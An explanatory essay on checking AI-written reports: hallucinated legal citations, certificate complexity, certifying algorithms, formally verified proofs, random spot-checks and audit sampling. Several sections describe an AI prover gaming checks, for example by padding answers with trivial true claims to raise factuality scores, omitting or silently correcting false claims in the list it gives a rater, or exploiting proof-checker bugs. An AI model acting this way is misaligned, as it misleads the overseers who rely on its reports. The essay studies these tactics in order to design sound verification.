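Lawyers have been making these errors in public, where judges and opponents look for them. Pfefferkorn explains in an article for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that Charlotin's database sorts the errors into fabricated cases, false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and reliance on cases that later courts have overturned. These correspond to failures at the first, second, third and fifth steps.

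The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). But the quarterly numbers fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and does not consider the total large.

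The decline is probably better evidence about invented cases than about misrepresented ones. Anyone can look up a case name in seconds, but noticing that a brief misdescribes a decision requires reading it. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), reported error rates of 17 to 33% even for legal research tools that retrieve real documents.

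Asking the prover to do the checking doesn't help much. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news agency report, describes a lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found that seven quotations in it either did not appear in the original rulings or misrepresented them.

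Courts have responded by requiring a person to do the check. The *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, issued by a federal judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, requires filers to certify that a human reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy and that every citation refers to a real authority. The Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Denver, gave a litigant's misuse of generative AI as an alternative ground for dismissing an appeal.

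The Tenth Circuit proposed a general rule in September 2026 and adopted one in November. From the start of 2027, lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). If they break the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or impose a fine. The September draft also covered the accuracy of the legal analysis, according to *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story. The Fifth Circuit had dropped a similar plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough.

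The objection has some merit, because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file. Like the accountant's signature, a signed certification is evidence because a false one can be expensive, but it does not show a judge that anybody opened the cited cases. It also moves the work of the first two steps from the court to the filer, who chose the citations and can check them with less effort. For the fifth step, the court still depends largely on the opposing lawyer, whose client pays for a search for whatever the brief left out.

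## Which claims have short, checkable evidence

A rater can never finish checking that a report left out nothing important, because that claim covers everything the prover could have included. Other claims take a minute to check, often because they have a different logical form.

Suppose a company hands over an archive of 10,000 emails. A prover can show that at least one of them mentions a merger by pointing to that email. To verify a claim that none of them does, a rater has to read them all, because even after 9,999 emails, the last one might mention it. At a minute each, that takes 167 hours.

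Certificate complexity measures this difference. It is the smallest number of items that settle the answer, if somebody who already knows the whole archive picks them. Write the archive as x = (x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is 1 if email i mentions the merger and 0 if it doesn't, and let f(x) be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the archive. A set S of positions is a certificate for x if

f(y) = f(x) for every possible archive y that agrees with x on S.

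The certificate complexity of f at x is the size of the smallest such set. For the 10,000 emails, it depends heavily on the claim:

| Claim | Emails to read if it is true | Emails to read if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| At least one email mentions the merger | 1 | 10,000 |
| At least 300 do | 300 | 9,701 |
| Exactly 300 do | 10,000 | 301 if more do, 9,701 if fewer do |
| Each of 100 folders, with 100 emails in each, has at least one that does | 100 | 100 |

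Proving or refuting the claim about folders takes 1% of the archive. One email with a mention from each folder proves it, and one complete folder without a mention refutes it. A rater with no prover to pick the emails might have to read all 10,000.

### Proving and refuting

A program can search 10,000 emails in a second, but complexity theory is mostly concerned with claims about too many cases for any computer to go through. Suppose a conference has 30 talks and 8 time slots, and certain pairs of talks must not coincide. There are 8³⁰, or about 10²⁷, ways to assign the talks to slots. A prover can show that a schedule without conflicts exists by producing one. The claim that no such schedule exists is about all 10²⁷ assignments.

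NP contains the problems whose true claims have short certificates, and co-NP contains those whose false claims have short refutations. "No schedule without conflicts exists" belongs to co-NP, since one good schedule refutes it. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and co-NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they differ, some true claims of this kind have no short certificate under any method of checking. Particular cases can still be easy to prove. For example, if nine of the talks have the same speaker, those nine are enough to prove that eight slots are too few.

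General claims can often be refuted by a single counterexample that is quick to check. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39, which might persuade a rater that it always does. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so one multiplication refutes the rule despite forty successes. But somebody has to find the counterexample first, and a rater has to be able to judge a single case. The claim "Every email in the archive is courteous" can't be refuted this quickly if people disagree about what is courteous.

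A general claim can also have a short proof when one reason covers every case. For any whole number n, n² + n is even because it equals n(n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

Vaughan Pratt proved in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate. This is hard to see, because saying that 8053 is prime means saying that none of the numbers from 2 to 8052 divides it. The certificate for 8053 consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The verifier first checks that 2⁸⁰⁵² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8053, which it does. The verifier then divides the exponent 8052 by each of 2, 3, 11 and 61, and checks that none of the four resulting powers of 2 leaves a remainder of 1. They leave 8052, 3497, 2180 and 6694.

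The test works because passing it means the powers of 2 leave 8,052 different remainders when divided by 8053, none of which shares a factor with 8053, and only a prime allows that many. Repeated squaring computes 2⁸⁰⁵² in 12 squarings and a few extra multiplications. Dividing 8053 by the 24 primes below 90 would still be quicker by hand. For a hundred-digit prime, trial division is impractical, but a computer can check a Pratt certificate almost instantly.

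The verifier must also confirm that the listed factors are prime, using smaller certificates of the same kind if necessary. Otherwise a prover could pass off 85 as prime by offering the number 4 and the factorisation 84 = 6 × 14. The remainder on division by 85 is 1 for 4⁸⁴ and 16 for both 4¹⁴ and 4⁶, so every other part of the test passes.

### Ordinary claims

Most claims in a report are less tidy than these. The table gives the best available certificate for eight ordinary ones.

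| Claim | Shortest certificate | Cost of checking it | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation: "These words are on page 31" | The document and the page number | One text search | The copy is genuine |
| Calculation: "The five regional figures add up to 418 million" | The five figures | One addition | The figures are right |
| Working program: "This program sorts every list correctly" | A formal proof that it meets a specification | Computer time, plus reading the specification | The specification matches what the user wants |
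| Schedule: "These 30 talks have no conflicts" | The schedule and the list of forbidden pairs | At most 435 comparisons | The list of forbidden pairs is complete |
| General rule: "Every payment over £10,000 has two signatures" | All such payments | One look per payment | The ledger is complete |
| Cause: "The new valves reduced leakage" | None; a randomised trial with its raw data comes closest | Hours or days of expert work | The trial ran as described, and its result applies here |
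| Forecast: "Leakage will fall next year" | None yet; next year's figure will settle it | A wait and one lookup | Everyone has agreed on the measure |
| Taste: "The report is well written" | None; a poll shows only how many readers liked it | One count | The readers polled are the ones who matter |

Running the sorting program on a thousand lists certifies only that it works on those lists. The claim about valves is harder to check because it compares what happened with what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. If the company drew lots to decide which 20 of 40 districts got new valves, a rater can check the draw, the readings and the arithmetic. Even then, the claim is only probable, because the draw might have given the valves to districts that would have done better anyway.

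Most of the claims that are hard to check in practice are absences, aggregates or forecasts. Checking "No regulator has ever fined the company" means searching every regulator's records, just as checking that no email mentions the merger means reading every email. "The average household bill is £412" depends on every bill, so a verifier who wants the exact figure has to read them all or trust somebody's total, although some totals have much shorter proofs if the verifier can question the prover. No amount of reading can certify a forecast today, because a prover can certify the data and arithmetic behind it but not the assumption that next year will resemble the last ten.

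### Making a claim checkable

A prover can often replace a claim that has no short certificate with one that does.

The simplest way to make a claim checkable with short evidence is to weaken it. "The company has managed its debt prudently" might become "The company's debt fell from 610 to 540 million between these two balance sheets", which a rater can check in a minute. Readers may then take the weaker claim as proof of the original one, even though debt can also fall because a company has stopped repairing its pipes.

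Another way is to refer to a closed list. "No regulator has ever fined the company" might become "The regulator's register of fines, as of 1 December, has no entry for Northfield Water". If the register is in alphabetical order, the prover needs to show only entries 412 (Northbrook Energy) and 413 (Northgate Gas), because Northfield Water would have to come between them. Sorting the list reduces the certificate for an absence from the whole register to two lines, though the rater still has to trust that the list is complete and in order.

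The prover can also use a certifying algorithm, which produces a witness along with its answer. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues set out the theory in a long survey in 2011. Mehlhorn and Schweitzer explain in *Progress on Certifying Algorithms* that such algorithms let users be sure of an answer without trusting the program that produced it.

One example is testing whether a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, is bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins different colours. Suppose the points are dinner guests, the lines join guests who have quarrelled, and the host wants to seat everybody at two tables without putting enemies together. An ordinary program outputs only yes or no, and the host has to trust the answer. Mehlhorn explains in a lecture that a certifying program outputs a two-colouring if the answer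 is yes and an odd cycle, a closed loop with an odd number of lines, if the answer is no.

The two-colouring is a seating plan, which the host can check by going once through the list of quarrels. An odd cycle is a ring of quarrels with an odd number of guests. If Ann has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cara, and Cara with Ann, any seating at two tables puts two people who have quarrelled together. In a longer odd ring, the guests must alternate between the tables, so the last ends up at the same table as the first, and those two have also quarrelled.

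The program finds these witnesses with little extra work. It puts one guest at the first table, that guest's enemies at the second, their enemies back at the first, and so on. If two enemies end up at the same table, the program traces each one back to the guest where their chains meet. The two chains are both even or both odd in length, so together they contain an even number of quarrels. The quarrel between the two enemies closes the loop and makes the total odd.

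With three tables, a seating plan still proves that the answer is yes, but nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that exists whenever the answer is no. If every no had a short certificate, NP and co-NP would be equal, because seating guests at three tables is as hard as any problem in NP.

Certifying algorithms can also turn a general claim into simple arithmetic. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* gives the example of the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. The 2013 paper uses an extended version of Euclid's method, which also returns two multipliers. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21 and the multipliers are −3 and 7, because

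−3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21.

The verifier can check by division that 21 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 21, so none can be larger and the verifier doesn't have to try larger candidates.

A quick check is enough only if someone understands why passing it settles the question. McConnell and colleagues therefore also require a simple proof that a valid witness implies a correct answer, according to *GraphTrials* (2024), which applies the idea to pictures of graphs. They even suggested that every algorithm should be certifying, according to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021). Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher had already built a large software library, LEDA, on this principle. They had good reason to, since LEDA's test for whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines once contained a bug that went unnoticed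 through two years of intensive use.

### Witness or wager

All three methods fail for some claims. A proposal called "witness or wager" would have a model support each substantive claim with a witness or a wager, or else stay silent. A witness is a justification that the verifier can check in a limited time, such as a derivation, a program with tests or a citation. A wager is a stated probability with the evidence for it. Silence, which includes saying "I don't know", earns no reward and no penalty. A model may wager only when no witness is feasible, because otherwise it could hedge on claims it could easily have proved.

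The proposal gives a condition for honesty to pay:

αP > Δ + C.

Here α is the probability of an audit, P the penalty for a misrepresentation the audit detects, Δ the gain from having the answer accepted, and C the cost of producing a witness. If acceptance earns 1 point, a witness costs half a point, and auditors examine one claim in twenty, the penalty must exceed 30 points.

This proposal is a sketch that nobody appears to have tested, and two parts look weak. A rater often can't tell whether a witness was feasible, so a model could wager on a claim it knew how to prove or refute. Wagers would also be graded immediately, by whether the evidence justifies the probability, so a persuasive case for a bad probability could earn full marks.

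For forecasts, a developer could instead wait for the outcome and penalize the model by the square of the difference between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the model assigns an event a 70% probability, its expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70% and about 0.27 for stating 95%. Stating the probability it actually assigns minimizes the expected penalty. But waiting doesn't help with matters of taste, or with claims about causes that nobody will ever test.

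### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Finding one other zero off the line would have refuted the hypothesis, but no list of zeros on the line could prove it, because there are infinitely many.

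The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), and in practice a computer has to check it. Reading the proof at a line a second would take 197 days without a break. A program called con-leche checked it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

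Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checking programs accepted it. The new certificate is more than 200 times shorter than the first, so the length of the first proof was a poor guide to how long a proof has to be. Neither version is easy to learn from. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

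Formal certificates have also become much quicker to produce. Hales writes that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

### What a person still has to read

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but someone still has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of Alpöge's code, shows that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The statement of the hypothesis itself is one sentence: if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2.

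That sentence depends on definitions, especially that of ζ. Here they come from Mathlib, a shared library that specialists had vetted before the proof existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that formalised the theory of ζ and a statement of the hypothesis for this library. Small details still matter. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. If that value were 0 and the statement lacked the words "neither 1", s = 1 would count as a zero off the line, and the statement would be false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

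The reader must also look at the axioms, the statements a proof assumes without proving. A Lean file can declare anything as an axiom, including the theorem it is supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones that most of Mathlib uses.

The checking program could also be wrong. Lean relies on a small core program, the kernel, to check every proof. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in the kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a proof checker that has been formally proved never to accept a proof of a false statement.

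The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that several independent checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere. They also wrote a separate file containing only the statement, using Mathlib's definitions, and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Alpöge therefore had no control over the wording of the claim they checked.

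### The gap between a claim and its formal version

Most theorems do not have such a well-vetted statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, attempts to state Fermat's Last Theorem in two lines: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover this mistake because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If "for all" became "for some", a beginner could prove the statement, and the checker would accept the proof.

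Reading the statement can itself take a lot of work. According to Xena, a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its statement means, and Xena's author had not met anybody who had carefully checked the hardest of them. According to the post, the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system proved it. Most mistakes in a list of this kind would make the theorem false, so the proof is reasonable evidence for the statement, though not a certificate that it is right.

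Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the paper's main theorem. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its headline theorem in Lean is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw a paper released with Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

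Outside mathematics, the gap between a formal rule and what people mean by it is usually wider. Suppose a company wants a program that never pays the same bill twice. A model writes one and proves that no invoice number ever appears twice among the payments. The proof is valid, but a supplier who sends the same bill as "INV-114" and "INV 114" still gets paid twice. A checker can't detect the mistake, because the rule itself doesn't match what the company meant by "the same bill". Somebody who knows how suppliers number their invoices might notice it by reading the one-line rule, without reading the program or the proof.

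## Random spot-checks and what a pass shows

Even if every claim in the water company report came with a certificate, the contractor could check only five of the forty in ten minutes. A prover that could guess which five would need to be careful only about those. The contractor can prevent this with a spot-check, which means drawing five claims at random from a list fixed beforehand, checking them, and passing the report if all five are true.

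Suppose two of the forty claims are false. The first draw misses both with probability 38/40. If it does, 37 of the remaining 39 claims are true, so the second draw misses with probability 37/39, and so on. The chance that all five draws miss is

38/40 × 37/39 × 36/38 × 35/37 × 34/36 = (35 × 34)/(40 × 39) ≈ 0.76.

A report with two false claims therefore passes about three times in four. In general, let n be the number of claims, f the number of false ones and b the number the rater can check. There are C(n, b) equally likely ways to choose b claims from n, and C(n − f, b) of them avoid every false claim, so

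P(pass | f false claims) = C(n − f, b) / C(n, b).

If ten of the forty claims were false, the report would pass only 22% of the time. With a single false claim, the chance of passing reduces to 1 − b/n, so a rater who wants a 95% chance of finding it has to check 38 of the 40. Random checks usually expose a report with many errors, but reliably finding a lone error requires checking almost every claim.

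### The predictive value of a pass

A rater who has just passed a report needs to know how likely it is to be reliable. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, call this probability the predictive value of a pass. In their model, a reliable document has no false claims and an unreliable one has exactly f. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the document is reliable, and q the chance that an unreliable one passes. Bayes' rule gives

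predictive value = p / (p + (1 − p)q).

For the forty-claim report at even odds, the probability that the report is reliable after a pass is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.76) ≈ 0.57. The contractor has used the whole budget to raise it by only 0.07. A contractor who started at 0.90 would end at 0.92. A pass is only 1.3 times as likely for a reliable report as for an unreliable one, so it is weaker evidence than polish was before training. A failure proves that the report is unreliable, because a reliable report has no false claims.

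Long documents with a few errors are common. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos from company filings and used a program to check each claim against those filings. The agents averaged 48 to 63 claims per memo. The program flagged only 1.2 to 1.8% of the claims as contradicting the filings, but 37 to 41% of the memos contained at least one such claim. Human reviewers confirmed 188 of the 200 flagged contradictions they examined.

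Suppose a rater puts the chance that such a memo is free of these errors at 60%, and assumes that a bad memo has one error among its 50 claims. If five randomly chosen claims pass, the chance rises to 62.5%. If the rater instead assumes that a bad memo has two errors, the chance rises to 65%.

Spot-checks are more likely to catch a bad memo when errors cluster. If errors had been independent across claims, about 68% of the memos by OpenAI's Codex would have contained at least one. Only 37% did, because the bad memos averaged three errors each. Five random checks of a memo with 63 claims miss all three errors 78% of the time, whereas they miss a single error 92% of the time.

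### Longer documents

Bańka and Chudziak prove that if b and f stay fixed, the predictive value of a pass never rises as the document grows. The chance q is a product of b factors, one for each draw:

(n − f − j)/(n − j) = 1 − f/(n − j), for j = 0, 1, …, b − 1.

A larger n makes f/(n − j) smaller, so every factor grows, and so does q. (If the document has fewer than b true claims, q is 0, so it cannot fall.) A larger q lowers the predictive value. The table applies the formula to five checks, two false claims and even prior odds.

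| Claims in the document | Unreliable documents that pass | All documents that pass | Predictive value of a pass | Checks needed for a predictive value of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 61% | 0.82 | 5 |
| 20 | 55% | 78% | 0.64 | 10 |
| 40 | 76% | 88% | 0.57 | 20 |
| 80 | 88% | 94% | 0.53 | 40 |

Accepting a report is worthwhile only if the predictive value is at least L/(V + L), where L is the loss from accepting an unreliable report and V is the gain from accepting a reliable one. If the loss is four times the gain, a rater might insist on a predictive value of 0.8. The number of checks needed grows roughly in proportion to the report's length, so the contractor would need 20 checks, or 40 minutes, for the forty-claim report.

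To test the model, Bańka and Chudziak assembled documents from FEVEROUS, a collection of claims labelled according to whether text and tables support them. For each setting they built 1,000 reliable and 1,000 unreliable documents and ran 20 random checks on each. When the unreliable documents contained two unsupported claims, increasing document length from 10 to 80 claims raised the share of them that passed five checks from 0.220 to 0.880 and lowered the predictive value of a pass from 0.820 to 0.532. The results were almost the same with FEVER, a similar collection based on text alone.

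This agreement was close to guaranteed, because the simulated rater used the collections' own labels and never made a mistake. The tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how well a person or a model would check real documents. If a rater sometimes overlooks errors in the claims it checks, a pass is weaker evidence. The documents were also sets of separate claims rather than connected text. Every false claim counted equally, whereas financial auditors give large items a better chance of selection. The formula also requires values for p and f, which are usually guesses.

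Length is less of a problem when the number of errors grows with it. When a fifth of the claims were unsupported at every length, the predictive value fell only from 0.82 to 0.76. Models tend to make more errors per claim in longer answers. In one test in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), the share of correct claims in generated biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Length is a bigger problem for the rater when a document grows by adding claims that are certain to be true.

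### Padding with true claims

A prover can deliberately pad a report with true statements so that spot-checks are less likely to find the false ones. Suppose a report makes ten claims and two are false. Five random checks will find at least one of them 78% of the time. The prover then adds thirty statements that are bound to pass, such as that the company supplies water, that it has customers and that its financial year lasts twelve months. Five random checks now find a false claim only 24% of the time. A rater who knows the formula will trust a pass less, but the prover still benefits from the padding if the score sheet records only "pass" or "fail".

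When a text is scored by the share of its claims that are true, padding can raise the score even if a program checks every claim. FActScore, a widely used measure, splits a text into claims and reports the percentage that a reference source supports. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write biographies full of obvious facts, and its score rose from 54% to 83%. Training it instead to repeat safe facts in different words raised the score to 78%. They also falsified claims in ordinary biographies and found that, with enough padding, the falsified versions scored higher than the originals.

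Their remedy is a filter that removes repeated claims and gives little or no weight to claims that follow from something obvious, such as the fact that the subject is a person. With the filter, the biographies full of obvious facts scored 36% and ordinary ones 50%. A rater could apply a similar filter before drawing claims for a spot-check, but someone would have to decide which claims are trivial.

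Padding has also appeared in training without anyone asking for it. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment by researchers at Meta in which a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It said that Wildes was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but mostly irrelevant. The researchers therefore added a reward for answers that another model judged better than a reference answer.

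When the reward depended only on the share of true claims, their model gave much shorter answers, since one safe fact earns a perfect share. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a different reward that penalizes an answer if any part of it conflicts with the evidence. Extra true claims can't offset an error under that rule, but applying it requires checking the whole answer.

### What makes a draw valid

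The 76% figure for the water company report holds only if the list of claims is complete and fixed before the draw, the prover can't predict which five claims the contractor will draw, and the contractor checks them against records that the prover can't change.

The conference schedule that Zhang and colleagues use as an example meets all these conditions. The organizer writes down every requirement before questioning the model, draws one at random, and compares the entries the model cites with the original records. If one of 100 requirements is broken, each draw has a 1% chance of finding it, whatever the model replies. Their organizer makes each draw from the full list, so the same requirement can come up twice. Reducing the chance of missing the broken requirement below 5% would take 299 draws, but going through the whole list once would take only 100 checks. For a short list, the organizer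 should cross off each requirement after checking it, as the formula for the forty-claim report assumes.

A random spot-check cannot draw a claim that is missing from the list. The PCAOB oversees auditors of American public companies. Its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, requires every item to have an opportunity to be selected and warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for bills that a company left out of its accounts can instead sample later payments, where the missing bills may show up. Similarly, drawing claims from the water company report cannot reveal an important fact that the report leaves out.

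The draw needs a real source of randomness, and a language model is a poor one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls, and when they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a newer model, also failed tests of random choice in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), where reordering a list of options changed which ones the models favoured. If a model rater picks the claims to check, a prover could learn through training which positions the rater tends to skip.

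To generate a starting number for an audit of Colorado's 2025 election, officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice at a public meeting, one for each digit, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Orange County, California, lets members of the public help roll the dice. According to the county's page *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed*, a published program combines the resulting number with a list of the ballots to select the sample, so observers can reproduce it. In a spot-check of a written answer, the rater should draw the random number only after the answer is final, because a prover that knew the number earlier could run the same program and put its false claims where the sample would miss them.

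Random draws ignore what the rater knows about where errors tend to be. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 financial briefs with nine figures, one of them wrong, and let it look up one figure in each. It found the error 32% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. But across budgets of one to nine lookups, it caught 89% of the errors that left the same number in the brief twice, and only 44 to 67% of other kinds. A prover that learned this could avoid duplicates. A rater can spend some checks on suspicious claims and the rest on random ones, but the formula applies only to the random checks.

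Even a well-drawn sample is useless if the prover controls the records used to check it, as the lawyers in the Avianca case did when they themselves supplied the decisions they had cited.

### Who splits the text into claims

A report is written in paragraphs, so someone has to turn it into a list of claims before any can be picked at random to check. The prover is a convenient choice because it can attach evidence to each claim while making the list, but it can also use this role to undermine every part of the check.

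The simplest trick is to leave the false claims off the list. The report then always passes, whatever the budget. The prover can also correct a false claim when listing it, so that the rater checks a true statement while the false one stays in the report. This can happen without intent to deceive. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how a program that splits a biography into claims may alter a birth date, giving the biography a misleadingly high score.

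Even a complete list of claims can mislead through its size. Suppose a report makes eight true claims and two false ones. The prover splits each true claim into four small ones ("Northfield Water exists", "Northfield Water has an annual report" and so on) and combines the two false claims into a single item. The list now has 33 items, one of them false. The report is unchanged, but its chance of passing five random checks rises from 22% to 85%.

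If the prover splits the text into claims after learning which positions the rater will check, it can put true claims there. If the rater is a model, the prover may not need to know the positions, because the order of the list can influence which claims the rater picks. The prover can also list a weaker claim than the one in the report, such as "The annual report gives a 12% fall in leakage" instead of "Leakage fell by 12%".

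The rater can avoid most of this by using a separate program to split the text. Such programs can split text well when nothing rewards them for splitting it badly. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. One claim misstated the answer, and three other claims were missing from the extracted set. Luo and colleagues examined 500 extracted claims and found that all kept the memo's meaning, though 4% started or ended in the wrong place.

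The program in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) copies each claim exactly as written, even if it looks wrong, to prevent silent corrections. But it lists at most ten claims per answer, so at least thirty of the forty claims about the water company would have no chance of being drawn from its list.

A rater could also pick whole sentences at random and check everything in each one. Ordinary software can number the sentences without interpreting them, so the prover would have no list to manipulate. But the prover could still pad the report with short, true sentences and put its false claims in a few long ones.

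## Sampling methods from financial auditing

A company's ledger may hold a million entries, and checking one of them can mean finding an invoice, a delivery note and a bank record. Auditors decide how much error would matter, then check enough randomly drawn entries to show, at a stated risk of being wrong, that the ledger contains less error than that. They do not promise that every entry is right. This aim is more modest than finding a single false claim, which took 38 checks in a report of forty claims. Showing that fewer than 5% of the claims are false takes at most 59 checks, however long the report is, provided that all 59 claims checked are true.

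American auditors follow the PCAOB's standard AS 2315. Many others follow an international standard, ISA 530, in national editions such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) and the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025). In August 2026, the IAASB, which writes the international standards, proposed revising three related standards, including the one on audit evidence, but not ISA 530 (IAASB 2026).

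### Planning the sample

Suppose the model writes a longer report on the water company, with 400 claims. In ISA 530's terms, these claims are the population, the whole set the rater wants to draw a conclusion about, and each claim is a sampling unit.

The rater has to decide what counts as an error before checking anything, because a rater who decides later will be tempted to excuse the errors they find. In IAASA's example, an auditor tests whether customers owe what the ledger shows. If the company credited a payment to the wrong customer, the total owed is still correct, so the auditor may not count this as an error in that test. A rater might similarly decide that rounding 12.4% to 12% is acceptable but that citing the wrong year's accounts is not.

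The auditor next sets the tolerable error rate, the largest share of wrong items they will accept in the full set. For tests of whether staff followed a procedure, such as approving each payment, the PCAOB suggests 5% or less if the auditor wants strong assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more if other tests will also provide assurance.

The rater also has to accept some sampling risk, which is the chance that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a full check. The sample may lead the rater to accept a bad ledger, which is a failure of soundness, or to reject a good one, which is a failure of completeness. IAASA considers the first error more serious for auditors, because a wrong rejection usually leads to extra work that corrects it. Raters often do no such extra work, because their verdicts go straight into a training set.

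### Fifty-nine clean checks

Let the tolerable rate and the accepted risk both be 5%. If exactly 5% of the claims are false, a random draw finds a true one with probability 0.95, and n draws are all true with probability 0.95ⁿ. The rater therefore needs

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4, or 59 claims. If more than 5% are false, a clean sample is even less likely. Auditors call this attribute sampling, because each item either has the attribute in question or lacks it. The PCAOB's own example is almost the same: with a tolerable rate of 5%, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may accept.

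The calculation assumes a very long list. A shorter list needs fewer checks, because each true claim that the rater crosses off raises the share of false claims among the rest. For 400 claims, 55 checks are enough, and for 40 claims, 31 are enough. At two minutes a claim, 55 checks still take nearly two hours. The contractor with ten minutes and 40 claims can check only five. If all five pass, the contractor can conclude, at 5% risk, only that fewer than 18 of the 40 claims are false.

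A developer is in a better position. If the model writes 1,000 forty-claim reports in a month, the developer still needs to check only 59 of the 40,000 claims, which twelve contractors could do in ten minutes. The contractors should sample from the whole month's claims rather than take five from each of twelve reports, because errors tend to cluster in the same report. Finding no errors would show that the model gets fewer than 5% of its claims wrong overall, though any particular report could still be full of errors.

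### When a sampled claim is wrong

Suppose one of the 59 claims is false. The best estimate of the error rate is 1/59, or 1.7%, which sounds fine. But if 5% of the claims were false, a sample of 59 would contain at most one of them with probability

0.95⁵⁹ + 59 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 0.20.

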